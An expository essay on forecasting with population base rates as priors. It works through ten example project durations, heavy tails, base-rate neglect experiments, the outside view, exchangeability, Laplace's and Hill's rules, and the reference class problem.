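# Using population base rates as priors for an unknown case, and the problem of heavy-tailed populations

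## Populations, base rates and priors

People often have to estimate a quantity for a case when they know only what kind of case it is. A council may want to know how many months a computer system it has commissioned will take, or a publisher how many copies an unwritten novel it has signed will sell. A sensible first step is to find out how earlier cases of the same kind turned out and use the spread of their outcomes as a provisional answer. Statisticians and psychologists have written at length about this practice, and philosophers of probability have argued over what justifies it. It works best when the cases are of broadly similar size, but in many populations they are not. A handful of books can outsell all the others together, for example, and the forecast then depends heavily on how the forecaster describes the population.

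The *reference class* is the population to which a forecaster assigns the unknown case. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in that class. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a project will finish at all, the base rate is a single proportion. For a question about a quantity, it is the distribution of values in the class. A *prior* is the probability distribution someone holds for the unknown before using evidence specific to the case.

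In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls a forecast based only on a case's category a "baseline prediction". His example is guessing a woman's height. If a forecaster knows only that she lives in New York City, the baseline prediction is the average height of women in the city. If the forecaster then learns that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, the estimate moves up from that average.

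*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes base rates from priors, although the two coincide in the simplest cases. A base rate is information about the outcomes of similar cases, even if the forecaster learns it last. A prior is defined by its place in the order in which information arrives, so a forecaster can hold one without any statistics. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, the forecaster Ryan Beck cautions against treating every case as a random draw from a population. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random from it has a 5% chance of having red hair. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the last fifty years (Beck's figures are invented), 5% might be a fair starting point for next year, but next year is not picked at random, and a missile test is a political decision.

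### Ten projects

Suppose an organisation has records of ten finished projects of one kind, which lasted 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 14 and 60 months, and is about to start an eleventh. The base rate for taking more than a year is two in ten. The base rate for how long a project takes is the whole list of durations, which can serve as a prior for the eleventh project as long as nothing known about that project sets it apart from the other ten.

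A *percentile* marks a position in the ordered list. For example, a quarter of the cases lie below the 25th percentile. The *median* is the 50th percentile, which here falls midway between the fifth and sixth projects, at 3.5 months. The 25th and 75th percentiles, called the quartiles, are 2 and 6 months if we take them as the medians of the five shorter and the five longer projects. (Some software interpolates and returns 2.25 and 5.75.) The *interquartile range*, or IQR, is the interval between the quartiles and holds the middle half of the cases.

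The *mean* is the total divided by the number of cases. Here it is 100 months divided by ten projects, or 10 months. No project lasted close to 10 months. Eight were shorter, one took 14 months, and one took 60.

*Dispersion* is how far apart the cases lie. One measure of it is the width of the IQR, which is 4 months here. Another is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is about 17 months here. *Skew* is lopsidedness. This population has a strong skew to the right, since the shortest project lies 2.5 months below the median and the longest lies 56.5 months above it.

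The 60-month project affects some of these figures much more than others. Leaving it out or making it ten times as long gives these results, in months.

| | All ten projects | Without the longest | Longest takes 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Quartiles | 2 and 6 | 2 and 5.5 | 2 and 6 |
| Mean | 10 | 4.4 | 64 |
| Standard deviation | 17 | 3.7 | 179 |

A forecaster who reports only the median and the IQR would therefore give the same forecast whether the longest project on record took five years or fifty. This is useful if the 60-month figure is a typing error, but much less useful if the forecast is used to budget for staff. Ten projects at the median length would take 35 months of work in total, but these ten took 100.

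### Skew and heavy tails

Skew and a heavy tail often occur together, but they are different properties. Skew is asymmetry, while a heavy tail concerns how quickly extreme values become rarer as one moves away from the bulk of the cases. That rate is usually compared with the exponential distribution, in which every further step of the same length removes the same fraction of the remaining cases. In an exponential population with the same median as the ten projects, half the members last longer than 3.5 months, a quarter longer than 7, and an eighth longer than 10.5. This population is clearly skewed to the right, with a mean of about 5 months, yet only about one project in 145,000 would last more than 60 months.

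In a second population, the share of projects lasting longer than a given duration halves each time that duration doubles. Half of the projects last longer than 3.5 months and a quarter longer than 7, as before, but an eighth last longer than 14 and a sixteenth longer than 28. About one project in 34 lasts more than 60 months. The median and upper quartile are the same in both populations, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. The second population also has no finite mean. Each band of durations, from one doubling to the next, holds half as many projects as the band below it, but those projects are about twice as long, so every band adds the same amount to the total and there is no last band.

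A distribution has a *heavy tail* when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Some writers reserve the term for the more extreme members of this family. A symmetric distribution can have a heavy tail on each side, so heavy tails don't imply skew.

Ten cases are far too few to show which sort of population produced them. A 60-month project would be very unlikely under the exponential above, but an exponential with a mean of 10 months would produce one in about every 400 projects. A forecaster with only these ten durations needs more data and a proper test before choosing between the two shapes.

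Caltech researcher Adam Wierman illustrates the practical difference with a thought experiment in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*. He imagines a poll of 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. The large total of heights probably means that many of the students are a little over six feet tall, perhaps because the basketball teams are in the class. Wierman calls this pattern a "conspiracy". The large total of followers probably means that one student is a celebrity with about a million of them, a pattern he calls a "catastrophe". The ten projects fit the second pattern, since one project accounts for 60 of their 100 months.

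### Base-rate neglect

The modern interest in base rates as a forecasting tool grew out of research on people's failure to use them. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen complained in 1955 that clinicians used fallible tests to predict rare outcomes such as suicide without considering how rare those outcomes were. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 114 psychology graduate students a short sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather unsociable young man, and asked them to rank nine fields of graduate study by how likely he was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood rankings followed resemblance almost perfectly (correlation 0.97) and were negatively correlated with the estimated sizes of the fields (−0.65). More than 95%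 of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, a field the third group estimated to be about three times as large. The students ranked the fields this way even though they had little faith in the sketch, which came from projective personality tests. Their median estimate was that such tests would point to the right field 23% of the time.

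A second experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to a forecaster who knows only the kind of case. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. One description said that Dick was thirty, married, able, and well liked by his colleagues, details that have no bearing on whether he is an engineer. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance that he was one. Kahneman and Tversky then asked about a man drawn at random, without describing him, and the groups' median answers were 30% and 70%, both correct. People used the base rate correctly when they had no other information, but ignored it when they also had an uninformative description.

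People also neglect base rates in problems without personality sketches. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) discusses a problem in which 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who names the colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue. If 100 such accidents involved cabs in those proportions, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue, so the chance that the cab was Blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. The typical answer is 80%, the reliability of the witness. When the experimenters left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%.

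Bar-Hillel (1977) argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant to the particular case, and that they combine two pieces of information only when both seem equally relevant. Tversky and Kahneman's work on the cab problem offers some support. They found that the median answer falls from 80% to 60% when the two companies are equal in size and the 85% is the Green company's share of *accidents*. People can then take the figure as a sign that Green's drivers are more reckless, which makes it seem relevant to the cab in question.

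People have a strong tendency to neglect base rates, but they don't always do so. Tversky and Kahneman themselves report that when other researchers used uninformative descriptions much like Dick's, people relied entirely on the base rate. They also report that in most studies, the description weakened the base rate's influence without eliminating it.

### The outside view

In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft of the textbook, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or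 taken more than ten. Fox's own written estimate had been in line with everyone else's, and he had never connected it with what he knew about other teams. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on other teams a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method, which seems right for a single case. Fox's answer also can't be reduced to one number. If the teams that gave up count as slower than any that finished, the median for all teams is somewhere towards the top of the seven-to-ten-year range, but there is no mean because the teams that gave up have no finishing time.

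Kahneman and Tversky gave the general version in their 1977 report, which distinguishes *singular information* about the case itself (for a new novel, its author and plot) from *distributional information* about the outcomes of similar cases (how novels sell). They coined the term *planning fallacy* for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of projects running late. They traced it to an "internal approach", in which the planner works through the parts of the plan and leaves out each possible problem because it looks unlikely. But if a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. Their remedy was an "external approach", in which the planner sets aside the individual hazards and considers how long such projects usually last. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and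 Bold Forecasts*, blame over-optimistic forecasts on an "inside view", and the two approaches are now known as the inside view and the outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes reference class forecasting, a practical method that planners have since built on the outside view.

In the 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky also suggest a procedure for combining the two kinds of information, though they did not test it systematically. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates its distribution, makes an intuitive guess about the case, judges how well such guesses usually predict, and moves the guess towards the class average accordingly. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80%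 into a predictability score of 0.6 (twice 0.8, less 1) and arrive at 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions had no predictive value, the score would be zero and the forecast for every book would be the class average of 4,000. But book sales are a standard example of a heavy-tailed quantity. A few bestsellers can raise the average well above what most books in the class sell, just as one long project raises the mean of the ten above eight of them, so a forecast of 4,000 copies for every book may be too high for most of them.

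## Turning a population into a prior for one case

To forecast the eleventh project from the ten finished ones, a forecaster has to turn a fact about a group into a probability for one member. A single assumption is enough if the forecaster has a record of every member of the population, but the records are usually only a sample, so the forecaster must also decide how far to trust them.

### From a frequency to a single case

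The simplest version of the argument is the *statistical syllogism*. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn gives the example of a neighbour's dog called Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas and Flint is a dog, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Philosophers call the step from the population's frequency to the single case's probability *direct inference*, and insurers and weather forecasters use it every day. Thorn treats the frequency as a *defeasible* reason, which means that further information can overturn it even though both premises stay true. For example, Flint also belongs to other classes, such as dachshunds and brown dogs, which may have different rates of fleas.

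The syllogism doesn't explain why the proportion among many dogs should determine how strongly to believe something about one of them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti offered an explanation in 1937 with the idea of *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster if reordering them would change none of the forecaster's probabilities. For example, if two projects are exchangeable, "the first takes 60 months and the second takes 2" is just as probable as the reverse. The projects themselves may be very different, because exchangeability describes what the forecaster knows about them.

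If the forecaster also knows the frequency in the whole population, direct inference follows by counting. The textbook chapter *Inferences from frequencies* (2025) shows this with three rocks that look alike, two of which contain the mineral haematite. The rock without haematite could be the first, the second or the third, and exchangeability makes these three arrangements equally probable. The first rock contains haematite in two of them, so the probability that it contains haematite is 2/3, the same as the frequency. In general, if K of N cases have some property, every choice of which K cases have it is equally probable, so any given case has the property with probability K/N.

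The same argument works for quantities. If a forecaster knew the durations of eleven projects but not which duration belonged to which project, each duration would have a 1/11 probability of belonging to the project in question. The forecaster's prior for that project is therefore the whole distribution, including its extreme values. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe statistical inference in general as reasoning from a population to a new individual, and use exchangeability to connect the two.

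### When the forecaster knows nothing else

People often say that a base rate is the right forecast when "nothing else is known" about the case. This has to mean that the forecaster knows nothing that distinguishes the case from the others in a way that bears on the outcome, because forecasters always know something else about it. The eleventh project, for example, has a name, a start date and a manager. Its name probably doesn't bear on the outcome, but having a manager who has never run a project before probably does, even if the records don't mention managers and so offer no frequency to use instead. The way the case came up can matter too. If the board asked for a forecast because it was already worried about the project, the request is itself a reason to expect the project to take a long time.

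Exchangeable cases don't have to resemble one another. In *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, Gelman (2022) recalls that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1972 to an exchangeable prior for a set of schools because schools and their students differ widely. Gelman thinks Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical". The ten projects differ in length by a factor of sixty, but they are still exchangeable for someone who could not have told in advance which would be the long one. Gelman adds that if a forecaster has a variable that might predict the outcome, assuming exchangeability means setting its effect to exactly zero, which is almost always wrong. If there is no such variable, the model has to be exchangeable.

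A commenter on Gelman's post prefers to call exchangeability a choice about which information to use. Someone who knows only that a clinical trial appears in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical evidence, can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial there. If they learn that it is a phase 2 trial, they can treat it as exchangeable with the other phase 2 trials. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) builds a prior in this way from 178 comparisons with placebo in phase 3 trials. When a new trial reports an effect 1.96 standard errors from zero, the conventional threshold for significance, this prior divides the estimate by about 1.15.

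In *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, Rougier (2015) similarly says that treating a population as exchangeable means choosing to ignore everything about it except the values in the sample. Rougier thinks this choice is often expedient and sometimes fair.

The forecaster also ignores the order in which the cases occurred, and another commenter on Gelman's post objects to this. Twelve successes in a row surrounded by failures must lead to the same forecast as twelve successes scattered among the same number of failures. The earlier list of ten projects ran from shortest to longest. If the projects had also happened in that order, the latest three would have taken 6, 14 and 60 months, and few people would forecast 3.5 months for the next. A forecaster who had committed to exchangeability before looking at the dates would have to ignore the trend. It is sensible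 to treat exchangeability as provisional and drop it if the records show a pattern over time.

### Uniform and maximum-entropy priors

A forecaster who knows of no relevant population might try to express that ignorance with a *uniform* prior, which gives equal probability to equal ranges of the unknown quantity. But ranges that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another. Suppose we know only that a project will take between 1 and 100 months. What is the chance that it takes less than 10?

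| What the forecaster spreads evenly | Chance of less than 10 months |
|---|---|
| Duration in months | 9% |
| Logarithm of the duration | 50% |
| Speed (share of the project finished per month) | 91% |

Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which comes up in the discussion of Linch's (2020) forum post *What are some low-information priors that you find practically useful*. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet. The chance that a cube has sides shorter than 1 foot is 1/2 if side lengths are uniformly distributed and 1/4 if face areas are. A prior taken from a population doesn't have this problem. Eight of the ten projects took less than 10 months, and we would count the same eight if we recorded logarithms or speeds instead of durations.

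A *maximum-entropy* prior is the most spread-out distribution, as measured by entropy, that fits a few stated facts. For a quantity that can't be negative and has a known mean, it is the exponential distribution. With the ten projects' mean of 10 months, this gives a median of about 7 months, twice the recorded one, and a 30% chance of taking more than a year. But an exponential can't have a heavy tail, so a forecaster who supplies only the mean has ruled one out without evidence. Fixing the average logarithm and a minimum duration instead gives a power law, which has a heavy tail, so the choice of facts settles the main question for a forecaster worried about extreme cases.

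In a puzzle from the same discussion, a bag holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and a forecaster gives every possible colouring of the whole bag the same probability. After the forecaster draws 99 red balls, the probability that the last one is red is still 50%, because the colours are independent under this prior. If the forecaster instead gave equal probability to every possible *number* of red balls, that probability would be 100/101. Both priors are exchangeable, so exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will learn anything from a sample, and the forecaster also needs a view about how the population might be made up.

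De Finetti's theorem shows that anyone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable reasons as though each case were an independent draw from one fixed but unknown distribution, with a prior over what that distribution is. The forecaster who stayed at 50% was in effect certain from the start that each draw was like a fair coin toss.

Even a crude base rate from a relevant population is usually a better starting point than ignorance. Linch reports that about 29% of the yes-or-no questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus had resolved "yes", and suggests 29% as a starting point for a question one knows nothing about. Linch concedes that adding "not" to every question would change the figure to 71%. I don't think this weakens the suggestion much, because anyone who rewords a question knows they have done so, and the reworded question is no longer exchangeable with questions as originally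 written on Metaculus.

### A yes-or-no outcome

Suppose now that the ten projects are a sample from a larger population, and that 2 of the 10 took more than a year. When an outcome has occurred in k of n cases, Laplace's *rule of succession* puts its probability in the next case at (k+1)/(n+2). The rule assumes that before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every value of the unknown proportion between 0 and 1 equally likely.

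The formula can be derived by imagining a marker thrown at random onto a line, with the share of the line to its left as the unknown proportion. Then n balls are thrown at random onto the same line, and each one that lands to the left of the marker counts as a "yes". The marker and the balls are n+1 points, which cut the line into n+2 gaps. Because every throw is made the same way, the next ball is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps, even though the gaps usually differ in length. If k balls landed to the left of the marker, there are k+1 gaps on that side, so the probability that the next ball lands there is (k+1)/(n+2). For the projects this is 3/12, or 25%, slightly above the raw 20%.

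The rule is most useful for outcomes that haven't happened yet, since using their raw frequency would put their probability at zero. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, applies it to someone who was late to their first two meetings. The probability that they are on time for the third is (0+1)/(2+2), or 25%.

But with little or no data, the rule can give absurd answers. When n is zero it always gives 1/2, and the same chapter points out that this would have meant a 50% chance that the first US president would resign. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Under the rule, the chance of at least one success in the first m trials is m/(m+1). For something nobody has attempted before, the chance of success within a year is therefore 50% if a trial lasts a year, but 99.7% (365/366) if a trial lasts a day.

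Tom Davidson, who used the rule in a report for Open Philanthropy on when artificial general intelligence might arrive, found "severe problems" with it. In the online discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he notes that the choice of trial stops mattering once enough time has passed. For example, after fifty years without a success, the chance of success in the next year is about 2% with either yearly or daily trials.

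We can fix this by replacing the 50% with the success rate of a wider class. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases, one success and one failure, to the real ones. If we instead add v imaginary cases with the wider class's success rate, b, then after k successes in n real cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is (vb + k)/(v + n). The narrower record counts as much as the wider one when n equals v, so v should be large if the groups within the wider class tend to have similar success rates.

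Suppose that heads of state in general had resigned in 2% of their terms (an invented figure), and that v is 10. Our estimate of George Washington's chance of resigning would then start at 2%. By the chapter's count, there had been one resignation, Richard Nixon's, in 58 presidential terms by late 2021. Our adjusted rule then gives 1.2/68, or 1.8%, while Laplace's gives 2/60, or 3.3%. Even after 58 terms, Laplace's unrealistic starting point of 50% makes his estimate nearly double ours. Davidson's report similarly uses reference classes to help choose the probability of success on the first trial.

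When there are more than two possible outcomes, Rougier's version of the rule adds one to the count in every category. If ten cases fall into five categories with counts of 3, 2, 0, 5 and 0, the probabilities for the next case are 4/15, 3/15, 1/15, 6/15 and 1/15. Rougier proves that these probabilities can't be far wrong unless the forecaster had strong expectations beforehand. To check this, the forecaster imagines putting the next case in each category in turn and judges how probable each resulting set of counts seemed before any data came in. If the most probable set was at most 20% more probable than the least, none of the predictions can be off by more than 10 percentage points.

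Adding one to every category works badly for durations, because someone has to choose the category boundaries. With five bands, one of them for everything above 60 months, a project longer than any on record gets a probability of 1/15, or 7%. If we split that top band into five, the probability rises to 5/19, or 26%, though we have no new data.

### A quantity

We can avoid bands by using only the order of the cases. If the eleven projects are exchangeable, then before any has started, each is equally likely to be the longest, so the probability that the eleventh is the longest is 1/11. In general, the last of n+1 exchangeable cases exceeds every earlier one with probability 1/(n+1), or at most that if ties are possible. This holds for any shape of distribution, whether its tail is heavy or light.

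The same argument applies to every position in the order. Ten durations leave eleven gaps, including the one below the shortest and the one above the longest, and the eleventh project is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two pairs of our durations are tied, but the ties come from rounding to whole months.

| Duration of the eleventh project | Share of the ten records | Probability from the gaps |
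|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 month | 0 | 1 in 11 |
| More than 6 months | 2 in 10 | 3 in 11 |
| More than 14 months | 1 in 10 | 2 in 11 |
| More than 60 months | 0 | 1 in 11 |

If we used the raw list as the prior, we would be certain that the eleventh project could not take more than 60 months. Counting gaps instead gives a 9% probability that it will take longer than that.

The rule also shows that intervals taken from a small sample are too narrow. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) gives the probability that the next case falls between the r-th and s-th smallest values in a sample of n as (s−r)/(n+1). The quartiles of the ten projects, 2 and 6 months, are the third and eighth values. Six of the ten projects lie in that range, but the next project has only a 5/11 chance, or 45%, of doing so. The full range, from 1 to 60 months, has a 9/11 chance, or 82%, of containing the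 next project.

The chance of a new record grows quickly with the number of new projects. If the organisation starts ten more, the longest of all twenty is as likely to be among the new ones as among the old, so there is an even chance that at least one of the new projects will take more than 60 months.

Order alone doesn't always give an exact probability. A year falls between 6 and 14 months, so the rule puts the chance of exceeding it between 2/11 and 3/11. (Laplace's 25% lies in that range.) *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) describes *nonparametric predictive inference*, a method that gives both ends of the range as a lower and an upper probability. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) extends the method to cases whose values we know only to within an interval, such as a project that ended sometime between two inspections.

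The gap above 60 months has no upper end, so the rule can't give a mean. This gap adds about 5.5 months to the expected duration if a project that lands there lasts just over 60 months, and about 55 if it lasts 600. The shape of the tail determines how far beyond the record the next case might fall.

The argument from exchangeability gives 1 in 11 only before anyone sees the ten durations. Keeping that figure afterwards is a further assumption, which the statistician Bruce Hill introduced in 1968 for situations where the forecaster has little idea of the distribution's shape. The 1 in 11 is an average over samples, some with records that are easy to beat and others with records that are hard to beat, and a record of 60 months may be hard to beat. Even in the heavy-tailed population of the two compared earlier, only 1 project in 34 would last longer than 60 months. A forecaster who knew that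 the projects came from one of those two populations should therefore put the chance of a new record well below 1 in 11.

Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, defends the assumption as a reasonable expression of vague knowledge. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case against it. No standard probability model for an infinite exchangeable sequence gives Hill's rule at every step, and someone who always bet by the rule could accept infinitely many bets, each attractive on its own, and be certain to lose overall. The paper concludes that rank-based methods are suitable for checking a final forecast, but not as a set of beliefs to update. These objections matter little for a single forecast about the eleventh project, but someone who expects to revise that forecast as news of the project arrives should fit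 a distribution first.

*Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* (2026) uses the rule to build a complete distribution. Its method picks a gap at random, places a new value at random inside that gap, adds the value to the record and repeats. As the record grows, it converges to the distribution. But the method is for quantities between 0 and 1, so even the top gap has an upper limit. For durations, the forecaster would have to choose that limit.

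### Must the forecaster use the base rate?

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy, partly because few real tasks fit the simple framework they used as a standard. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, thought Koehler had still missed the difference between requiring people to set their probability equal to a base rate and permitting them to. Levi also wanted to allow for people whose probability is indeterminate, meaning that they hold a range of values rather than a single one.

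Anyone who accepts that the three rocks are exchangeable and that two of them contain haematite must give each rock a 2/3 probability of containing it, because any other figure breaks the rules of probability. But they don't have to accept exchangeability, which de Finetti insisted was a subjective judgement. A manager who vaguely senses that the eleventh project is unusual, but can't say in which direction, might reasonably hold a range of probabilities around the base rate.

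There is still a practical argument for staying close to the base rate. If 20% of projects in a population take more than a year, someone who offered even odds on whether each project would do so would steadily lose money. This shows only that a policy for many cases should match the frequency, so it doesn't answer Levi about a single case. It does suggest that anyone who departs from the base rate should have a reason they could apply to other cases too.

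A more technical objection is that direct inference can conflict with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that 20% of all projects take more than a year, and that 60% of projects with an outside contractor do. Direct inference gives a new project a 20% chance of taking more than a year if we don't know whether it has a contractor, and a 60% chance if we learn that it has one. If we learn that it has none, and we have no figures for projects without contractors, it seems natural to stay at 20%. But the probability before we learn about the contractor has to be a weighted average of the two probabilities afterwards, and any weight on 60% makes that average higher than 20%. The three answers are therefore inconsistent unless we were already certain that there was no contractor.

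The mistake is staying at 20%. If projects with contractors are slower than the rest, projects without them must be faster than average. For instance, if a quarter of all projects have contractors, only 6.7% of the others take more than a year. Once we know the new project has no contractor, it is no longer exchangeable with the whole population.

Critics reply that this makes direct inference too easy to undermine. A colleague can almost always say truthfully that there is *some* feature that lengthens projects and that this project lacks it. Strictly, we should then lower our 20%, though we have no idea by how much. Some philosophers avoid this by giving up the standard Bayesian rule for learning and choosing a new set of probabilities for each body of evidence, so the three answers never have to fit together. That seems a serious drawback for a forecaster who expects to update later. In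 practice the colleague's remark is true of nearly every project, so it hardly distinguishes this one and should hardly change the forecast.

Finally, a base rate from ten cases is very uncertain. Under Laplace's assumptions, two long projects in ten leave a 90% chance that the true proportion is between 8% and 47%. This uncertainty doesn't change a single yes-or-no forecast, because the 25% already averages over the possible proportions, but it does matter for forecasts about several cases together. If the next project takes more than a year, the one after it becomes more likely to as well, so the chance that both do is 7.7%, not the 6.3% you would get by squaring 25%.

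The number of cases also affects how quickly the forecast should change. The frequency of long projects is 20% whether the record shows 2 in 10 or 200 in 1,000. After three more long projects, the forecast under Laplace's rule rises from 25% to 40% in the small sample, but only from 20.1% to 20.3% in the large one. A forecaster should therefore report the number of cases along with the base rate.

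De Finetti found it reassuring that people who start with different priors usually come to agree once they have seen enough cases. Hill accepts this for outcomes that fall into a few known categories, but warns that it can fail for a quantity whose distribution could have any shape. The prior can then matter however large the sample is. This is especially true of the tail, since the sample has no values beyond its largest one.

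## Choosing the population and checking its records

A council's new computer system is a council project, a software project and a project built by a certain supplier. Suppose that 20% of the council's past projects took more than a year, as did 45% of comparable software projects and 70% of the supplier's projects. The forecaster must choose which of these base rates to use, which is known as the *reference class problem*. Exchangeability doesn't solve it, because the forecaster still has to decide which past cases are exchangeable with the new one.

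### One case in many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866, noting that any person or event has countless attributes and each one puts it in another class. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That can help when one class lies inside another, but the council's projects and the supplier's projects only overlap.

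Roth and Tolbert discuss a well-known puzzle about a rodeo in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025). Of 1,000 spectators, only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% based on all the spectators, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

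These figures show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid altogether, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return, even though the overall share of gatecrashers would still be about 99%. It therefore helps to check how rival classes overlap before choosing one.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide action meets some version of the reference class problem. Philosophers used to treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency in some class. The classical theory faces it too, because it defines a probability as a share of the equally possible cases, and someone has to decide which cases those are. That decision can matter a lot, as the conflicting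 uniform priors for a project's duration show. Subjectivists, who take probabilities to be degrees of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. But Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, since they leave it unclear why anyone should act on the numbers. Subjectivists who add that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies face the problem again, because they have to say which frequencies.

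Hájek thinks we can give up looking for Alfred's one true probability. In his view, probabilities are always conditional on a description, so 99% for Alfred as a spectator and 10% for Alfred as a Scout don't contradict each other. But he concedes that this leaves open which probability to act on, which the forecaster needs to know.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". For Höltgen, every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces the case to a few features and turns those into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably treated her as a woman with a particular mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors might have used other features or a different table,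 and in Höltgen's view none of them would have been measuring a true risk inside the patient. A forecaster should choose a method they expect to be *calibrated* on the cases they care about, meaning that its probabilities for those cases add up to the number of events that occur. A method that gives each of fifty projects a 20% chance of taking more than a year is calibrated on them if ten do.

This test is useful, but forecasts based on rival classes can all pass it. Forecasts of 20% for every council project and 70% for every project by the supplier can both be calibrated, and the new system belongs to both groups. Höltgen also accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few decisions with very high stakes, such as choosing a cancer treatment.

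Roth and Tolbert explain why the number of forecasts matters. Suppose two hospital models predict which patients will be readmitted, and both are right on average for every group anyone has checked. For 1,000 patients, however, one model forecasts a 40% chance of readmission and the other 20%. Those patients form a reference class, and at least one model must be wrong about it. Once the hospital knows how many of them came back, it can find and correct the error. By repeating the check, it can remove large disagreements that affect many patients. A council with one computer system doesn't have a thousand disputed cases to check, and Roth and Tolbert agree that the problem remains for a single individual.

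Höltgen's view therefore suits an insurer better than it suits the council. Heavy tails make the council's position more common than it looks, because even someone who makes hundreds of forecasts may see only a few of the outcomes that matter most. A method can correctly predict how many projects will take more than a year and still be badly wrong about the total months of work if two or three projects account for most of those months.

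### Too many outside views, or none

People often talk about "the" outside view, although a case can have more than one. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo says the phrase now covers almost anything. He had heard it used for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting by feel for a suspected bias, and distrusting any conclusion that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The research in favour of the outside view is about reference classes, so it doesn't support the other methods. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, and to say "analogy" when they have only a few loosely similar cases.

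A forecaster who decides to use a base rate must still choose a population, and that choice depends on some theory of what drives the outcome. For example, if share prices move more or less at random from their current level, the useful population for forecasting a price six months ahead is the share's percentage changes over earlier six-month periods, and its price levels over the past year hardly matter. The forecaster should be ready to defend the theory behind the choice.

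Planners often make the opposite mistake and think that no class fits their case. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, that their project was unique and so hard to compare with others. The managers of 59 projects answered 7 or higher. The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found a precedent for each of the 59 in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a 10 to the first installation in the Czech Republic of a standard warehouse package that the company already ran for clients in nearly 1,000 other locations.

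This is good evidence that planners can nearly always find a class if they look for one, but weaker evidence that the class will be a close match, since the researchers themselves decided what counted as similar. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), the working paper behind the article, reports that the Czech manager did have one real difficulty, a lack of local developers who had worked with the software.

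The researchers also think that believing a project is unique makes it go worse. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. But the managers rated their projects after finishing them, and people may well call a project unique because it went badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede in the working paper that their statistics can't rule this out. They also found no link between perceived uniqueness and late delivery.

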